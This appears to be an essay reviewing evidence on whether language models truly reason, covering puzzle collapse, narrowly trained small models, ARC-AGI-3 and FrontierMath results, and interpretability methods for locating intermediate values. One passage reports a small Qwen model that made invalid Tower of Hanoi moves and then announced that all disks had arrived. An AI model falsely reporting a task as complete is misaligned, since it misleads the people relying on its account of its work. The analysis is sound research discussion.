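Accuracy can appear to collapse even when the model is equally good at every move, because random errors accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that the fall in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fits this account, and attributes the fall to such errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. Its version of the puzzle used randomly labelled disks, which ruled out memorised lists of moves.

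This explanation probably accounts for much of the effect, but it doesn't fit some of the details. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move however many disks there were. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th move with 12 disks. Its error rate may rise when there are more disks to keep track of. To test whether random sampling caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still failed at eight disks. This rules out only one source of error, because a model can make mistakes without random sampling.

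*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of any single answer wasn't the cause. Accumulated errors could still be, because the model had to make hundreds of moves without a mistake. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled from four disks onwards. They usually avoided illegal moves but failed to plan, going back and forth without making progress.

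On River Crossing, once the researchers had excluded the impossible cases, the model solved versions with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. These versions need no search, because one pair can stay with the boat and take the others over one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how much inference it takes.

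Some failures do look like imitation of a solution. *BeyondBench* includes a small Qwen model's attempt at the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at step 23, continued with invalid moves until step 63, and then announced that all the disks had arrived. Sixty-three is the right number of moves for six disks, so the model seems to have been reproducing what a solution looks like without keeping track of the disks.

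Bubeck's claim in Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer collapse may hold for these puzzles, but he works for OpenAI and made the claim in an interview rather than a published test. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar failure in two recent models, Sol (apparently GPT-5.6 Sol) and Opus, on a different task. At a depth of 127, each model solved three of 100 problems. At 255, Sol solved one and Opus solved none. Every request ran to completion, so cut-off answers don't explain the low scores. When the model could write and run code, it was right 44 times out of 50.

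Newer models may therefore have moved the point of collapse without removing it. The gain from using code shows that a model can often specify a computation that it can't carry out in text. Shojaee and colleagues argue that such tools don't improve reasoning, and compare them to software that solves integrals for a student. The comparison works for a textbook algorithm, but for an unfamiliar problem, most of the inference may be in deciding what the program should compute, as they partly accept.

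### Training a small model from scratch

Outsiders can't be sure which problems are new to a commercial model. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) avoided this uncertainty by training a small model on data they controlled completely. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes the experiments. The tasks were simple operations on letters, such as moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet or rotating a word so that "APPLE" becomes "EAPPL". After the model learned to write out the steps, the researchers changed the rule, the length of the words or the format of the prompt.

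The model failed quickly in each case. After training on four-letter words, it added or dropped letters when given words of three or five letters. Putting irrelevant tokens in front of the word also disrupted the model. The researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" and say it depends on the test resembling the training data.

Failure on longer and shorter words is better evidence than failure on a new operation. A model that has learned only one operation has no information about what a different one requires, and a person who had never come across it would fail too. Researchers can explain a new rule to a large model, though, as Wu's group and Golikov's group did in their tests. When the word length changed, the model already had the information it needed, but it failed because it had learned a procedure for four letters instead of a general one.

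Whether large models have the same weakness depends on how they generalise from far more varied data. A small model trained only on four-letter words gets no evidence that length can vary, whereas a large model's training data includes the same operations on inputs of many lengths. Wu, Geiger and Millière's small network learned to follow chains of variables in new programs because its training data varied in the right ways, and in the pattern-completion study Llama3-70B applied a rule to random words. Results from a narrowly trained model therefore show what the training method can produce, but not what a broadly trained model has learned.

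The "mirage" argument also has an example from a large model. When a Gemini model was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, its reasoning correctly identified 1776 as a leap year, but its final answer was that 1776 was a normal year. The Decoder tried the question on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their reasoning modes, and both got it right. These three answers to one question are weak evidence for any general claim, and the question was already circulating with the paper when The Decoder tried it.

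Like the retrieval hypothesis, this view can be tested only if its supporters measure how similar a test is to the training data before they see the score. Zhao's group could do that with their own small model. For the largest models, nobody outside the companies that train them can do it, so researchers use problems that were new to everyone.

### Unknown games and unsolved problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. The player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, examines how the two models failed in spring 2026, when both scored below 0.5%. In one game based on reflection, Opus 4.7 noticed the mirror structure almost at once and solved the first level. GPT-5.5 noticed it too, but went on to consider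 Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi and never acted on the mirror idea. In another game, Opus 4.7 invented a theory about progress and conversion and spent the early game clicking on things that seemed important under that theory, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Both models drew conclusions from what they saw, but Opus held on to a false one and GPT-5.5 didn't use a true one. We would expect approximate retrieval to produce the list of familiar games, though people also compare new games with old ones.

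Scores have since risen sharply. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. Stored answers could not produce these results, because the player has to discover the rules of each game. But the difference between the two scores shows that success also depends on how the software preserves what the model has found out, so the scores don't measure the model's inference alone.

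Scores have risen similarly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch now considers the set too easy to separate the best models. The correction mattered because Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

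These results are strong evidence of ability but leave two doubts about whether the models used genuine inference. The problems aren't public, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of them, so outsiders can't fully rule out contamination. The test checks only the final answer, and a model can sometimes reach a correct number by spotting a pattern or guessing a formula it couldn't prove.

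A proof of an open problem avoids both doubts, because there is no answer to leak and every step has to hold. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can check that proof themselves. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). One manuscript, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, didn't follow the company's standard procedure.

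Some of the 722 manuscripts have Lean proofs, which guarantee that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Mathematicians will have to read the arguments in the others, and they have had the manuscripts for only a day.

If most of the proofs turn out to be correct, the model can't have recalled the ones that are really new, and it is very unlikely to have relied on a narrow shortcut, because one invalid step is enough to ruin a long proof. This would be better evidence of generality than any score on altered school problems, but it wouldn't show how the model found the proofs. The model may have derived them from a plan, or it may have produced a great many attempts from known techniques and kept those that passed a check. To tell which, we would need to know how many attempts failed and what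 role the checker played, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

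## How to design a test that separates the accounts

Many experiments on reasoning can't show whether a model's written steps, its internal states or the amount of computation caused the result, because they change two or three of these at once.

Wang gives several examples of methods that change more than one thing at once. Sampling many answers and taking a vote adds both computation and text. Training a model to reason without words, by feeding its last-layer activations back in as input, changes its internal states but also adds forward passes. Even filler tokens may help by making room for particular internal results. An effect that every account predicts can't separate them, even if it is large and statistically significant.

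### Conditions for a deciding experiment

Wang sets three conditions. The experiment must change the text, the internal states or the amount of computation separately from the other two. Each targeted change needs a control that matches it in everything except its target. The researchers must say beforehand which result would count for one account and against another.

His minimal design uses six versions of a task:

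1. The model solves the problem normally.
2. The experimenter changes the meaning of a relevant written step.
3. The experimenter puts in text of the same length that lacks the relevant meaning.
4. The experimenter changes a particular internal state.
5. The experimenter makes a comparable sham change to the internal states.
6. The model gets more computation, with no targeted change to its text or states.

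The text of equal length lets researchers check whether length alone explains the effect of a changed step, and the sham change helps them avoid mistaking general damage for a specific effect. Wang also wants researchers to measure when the model settles on its answer, since accuracy alone may not distinguish written reasoning from internal reasoning.

He adds further tests for any internal state that supposedly carries the reasoning. The state should predict the answer before the decisive step appears in the text, and damaging it should do more harm than a sham change. Copying the correct state into a failed attempt should correct the answer. In his experiments on GSM8K-Platinum, such copying raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points more than the matched control did.

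Matching the amount of computation is difficult. Wang adds up different operations, such as writing a token, calling a checking program or starting a new branch of a search:

total cost = sum over kinds of operation of (weight × number of operations)

With invented weights of 1 for a token and 20 for a call to a checker, 100 tokens and two calls total 140. Wang's winning methods led by only about two to three points, so other weights might have produced other winners. Methods with the same total can also differ in depth. A hundred dots count the same as a hundred tokens of working, but allow fewer successive operations.

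An experimenter can separate a value the network computed while reading the question from the value it later wrote down, because editing a written step leaves the earlier activations unchanged. The text and the internal states can't be separated completely, though, because a written step affects later tokens only through the activations at its position.

Even a perfect version of this design would only locate the process, so a test of inference also needs new problems and changed premises.

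### Judging the process as well as the answer

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to match their claims about reasoning to the evidence they collect. They define three levels. At level 0, a study reports only whether the answers were right. At level 1, it also publishes the written steps but doesn't test them. At level 2, it checks the steps, preferably with a program, and reports two figures:

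step validity rate = average over chains of (valid steps / all steps)

verified solution rate = chains in which every step is valid / all chains

Suppose a model writes two chains of four steps, one flawless and one with a single error. The step validity rate, which is the average share of valid steps per chain, is (1 + 0.75)/2, or 87.5%. The verified solution rate, which is the share of chains whose whole argument holds, is 50%.

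A model that had memorised 164 and wrote a correct derivation around it would still do well at level 2. Nwadike and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring the share of edits to a chain that change the answer in the expected way. I think this measure matters more than the level for judging inference, because it tests whether the answer depends on the steps.

They also suggest measuring accuracy at several token limits and averaging the results. A model that is right 20%, 60%, 90% and 90% of the time at four increasing limits scores 65%. Models that reach the answer in fewer tokens score higher. But a model that had memorised the answer would also reach it early, so a high score is better evidence of efficiency than of inference.

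They advise people who build benchmarks to include a program that generates new problems, a checker for the steps and a fixed format for writing them. They also recommend that studies report token limits, sampling settings and access to tools. They would call a benchmark without such checks a test of task performance, not strong evidence of reasoning.

### What a probe can find

A probe can learn to compute a value that the network never computed. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed a control task, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. If a probe predicts the real information with 95% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 90%, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the network computed that information.

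In the running example, the 2 and the 21 should also vary from problem to problem. If every problem uses da = 2ab − 21, a probe that can read ab can calculate da by doubling ab and subtracting 21. Varying the numbers prevents a linear probe from doing this, because it can't multiply two numbers together. The experimenter would still have to change da to find out whether the answer depends on it.

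### Patching and unnatural states

An experimenter can change activations by adding noise, setting them to a constant or copying them from another run. Several researchers prefer copying because it gives the changed part only values that it would have for some input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying networks from the inside, uses copied activations.

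The combination may still be one that the model never reaches on ordinary text. If the prompt implies that da is 81 but the copied activations encode 90, the model's answer may reveal little about how it normally works. The same problem affected the transplants at filler positions, where the original numbers remained in the prompt. Using several donor runs and copying as few activations as possible reduces the problem but can't remove it.

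### Finding an algorithm that isn't there

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, such as computing da first and then the answer. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, make corresponding swaps in both, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Information is usually spread over many activations, so researchers first apply a mathematical transformation, called an alignment map, meant to gather each variable in one place. They often train this map to make the answers match after the swaps.

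A match between an algorithm and a network is weaker evidence when the map between them is more flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm can match any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces it. An unrestricted map can effectively compute the algorithm itself and then select activations that lead to the required answer.

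They also trained flexible maps on real networks whose task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothetical algorithm notes the order of the names and picks the one that appears only once. With these maps, the algorithm fit language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and up to 100% of swaps succeeded. It also fit small trained models that couldn't do the task, though less accurately.

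One reply is that a map should work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data but failed on names that hadn't appeared there, so researchers need to hold back the names and numbers themselves. As a control, they can also train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, its success on the trained network means little.

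Researchers can also allow only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but not carry out arbitrary computations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causal variable in a non-linear form. Small recurrent networks, an older design, provide clear examples of non-linear forms. Sutter's group is less confident that the restriction is safe and cites studies suggesting that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If so, a linear map could miss a real intermediate result.

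A linear map can also find a false one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a network that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but uses only singular and plural to choose the verb. Suppose that two numbers describe its state:

- The first is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and later layers ignore it.
- The second controls the verb, with a negative value for "is" and a positive one for "are".

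"The man" is then (−3, −1) and "the woman" is (3, −1), and both take "is". If an experimenter replaces only the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions with that of "the woman", "the man" moves to (0, 2) and the network writes "are". The swap has transferred part of the difference in the first coordinate, which the network ignores, to the second, which determines the verb. This makes it look as though gender determines the verb. These values are invented, but Sutter and colleagues found such false features with linear maps in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

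Makelov and colleagues (2024) had described a similar illusion, in which an intervention works through a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway isn't necessarily a fault. I think they are partly right, since a successful swap is still evidence of what the network can do. But a pathway that was inactive without the swap can't explain how the model reached its original answer.

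Experiments that copy whole activations from another run are less vulnerable to these flaws because they don't train a map. The copied activations can still contain more than the variable of interest, so the problem used in the other run needs careful design.

### Which methods locate a variable

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues compares methods by how often a swap produces the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. In one task, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, then retrieves its letter. In another, it carries a 1 when adding two-digit numbers. For example, 17 + 25 is 42, but if an experimenter replaces the carry with the 0 from 30 + 47, a model that uses a carry should answer 32.

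The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the option, Gemma-2 2B | Carried 1, Gemma-2 2B | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a rotation of the activations (distributed alignment search) | 79 (96) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Select individual dimensions | 56 (76) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
| Select features from a sparse autoencoder | 48 (57) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
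| Swap all activations at the position | 43 (69) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

Distributed alignment search did best over the whole benchmark. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe activations with a few active features out of a very large number. Researchers often use these features because they are easier to interpret, but on the benchmark they were generally no better than the individual dimensions of the activations.

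No method clearly found the carry. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use one or may represent it non-linearly. The first explanation would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described. A better score on this task wouldn't settle whether the models use a carry, because Sutter's group found false features in two-digit addition. The advantage of distributed alignment search also needs qualifying, because researchers train it on the swaps that the algorithm predicts.

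The benchmark also includes a small network trained to use a known circuit, so results can be checked against the correct answer. Methods for finding circuits scored up to 0.81 on it, where 1 is perfect and random choice scored 0.44. Patching each connection individually scored 0.28, but the researchers ran that slow method on fewer examples, and it can miss connections that matter only in combination. Researchers should therefore first try a method on a network whose workings are known, where possible.

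### What outsiders can't test on closed models

Intervening on activations requires a model's weights, which only the developer has for many leading models. This is one reason Nwadike and colleagues favour written steps, which outsiders can inspect without access to the network. But some developers withhold the written steps too, as OpenAI did with o1. If only a summary is available, it may leave out a false start or repair a bad step, so checking its validity partly tests the summarizer. Editing the summary can't show whether the reasoning affected the answer, because the model didn't use the summary to produce it.

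Outsiders may also be unable to supply an altered chain or turn reasoning off. Without these controls, they can't run most tests of whether the model uses its intermediate steps, and comparisons with filler are unreliable. They can still change the prompt, which is enough to test whether answers depend on the premises and whether accuracy holds up on new problems. Generality also requires that the same process produced the answers, which they can't check.

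Running the missing tests on an open model helps only if the closed model works the same way. It would be better for outside researchers to publish a test design and its predictions, and for the developer to run the test and release every result, including failed interventions.

### A full test on the running example

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. It starts from the problem ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? The normal answer is 164.

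1. **Fresh values.** A program generates thousands of problems with new names and numbers, such as qf = 37; lu = 4qf − 58; what is 2lu + 15? (The answer is 195.) The researchers keep some names and numbers for the final test. They also vary the difficulty, since written steps can't raise accuracy if the model is always right without them.
2. **A changed premise.** With ab = 60, the answer should become 218. Other versions change each of the remaining numbers, or an irrelevant variable that should have no effect.
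3. **A swapped value in the text.** The experimenter changes "da = 81" to "da = 90" in the chain of thought and makes the model answer at once. If it uses the step, it should answer 3 × 90 − 79 = 191. The control is an edit of the same length to an irrelevant variable.
4. **The same swap in the activations.** The experimenter copies activations from a run in which da is 90, while the model is still reading the question. The model first answers without a chain, which shows whether the swap works at all. It then answers with "da = 81" written in its chain, so the internal and written values conflict. The control uses a donor run in which da is also 81.
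5. **Filler of equal length.** Dots replace the written steps, and the researchers compare accuracy with that of a full chain and of no chain.
6. **A new surface form.** A crate holds 51 jars, a pallet holds 21 fewer than two crates, and a lorry carries 79 fewer than three pallets. The lorry carries 164 jars. The researchers repeat the swaps on such problems, using the layers they chose for the equations.

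For the swap in the activations, a suitable donor problem is ab = 60; da = 2ab − 30; what is 2da + 5? Its value for da is 90 and its answer is 185. Each likely outcome then has its own number:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 191 | The activations carried da = 90 |
| 218 | They carried ab = 60, and the model recalculated da |
| 185 | They carried the donor's finished answer |
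| 164 | The model didn't use what they carried |

The next table gives the results that each account predicts. The two middle columns set the written value of da against the internal one.

| Account | Fresh values, changed premise and new wording | Text says 90, internal value is 81 | Text says 81, internal value is 90 | Dots replace the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate retrieval | Right on familiar forms, with more errors on unfamiliar ones | No reliable change to 191 | No reliable change to 191 | The gain is lost unless dots are an equally good cue |
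| Statistical view | Usually right, but less consistent after rewording | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |
| Written text carries the inference | Right if the written steps are right | 191 | 164 | Most of the gain is lost |
| Internal states carry the inference | Right if the internal process is general | 164 | 191 | Part of the gain may remain |
| Extra computation | No definite prediction | 164 | 164 | Most of the gain remains |
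| Mixture | Right unless memory interferes | 191 on some problems, 164 on others | The reverse | Varies with the task |

The researchers should also set thresholds before they begin. They might agree that the written-text account fails for this task if fewer than half of the text swaps produce 191, and that the internal-states account fails if activation swaps produce 191 no more often than the control does.

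### Results that would remain ambiguous

If the model answers 164 after both kinds of swap, the extra-computation account is only one possible explanation. The model may also have kept a second copy of da or recalculated it from ab. Changing the written and internal values together would help narrow the possibilities. An answer of 191 would suggest that either copy alone had been enough to preserve the original answer. An answer of 164 would suggest that the model recalculated da or that the intervention failed.

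The model might also have detected the error in the text. Letting it continue writing could reveal a correction, unless it made the correction without writing it out. The altered step should keep the model's usual format, because edits written by a person can have weaker effects than a model's own sentences.

If dots preserve most of the gain, the researchers could block them from attending to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did, to check whether the network computes da at the dot positions. If the gain disappears, the model may have needed the meaning of the steps, or only the successive computation that dots don't allow. No control can match that computation exactly without also giving the model something meaningful to read.

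Lower accuracy on the problem about jars could come from trouble understanding the language rather than from a failure of inference. The researchers could check this by asking the model to turn each story into equations and comparing only the problems it translates correctly. High accuracy would be easier to interpret if the same swaps also worked. Even then, a supporter of approximate retrieval could say that substituting numbers into short equations is a familiar procedure, unless they had named in advance a change that should make the model fail.
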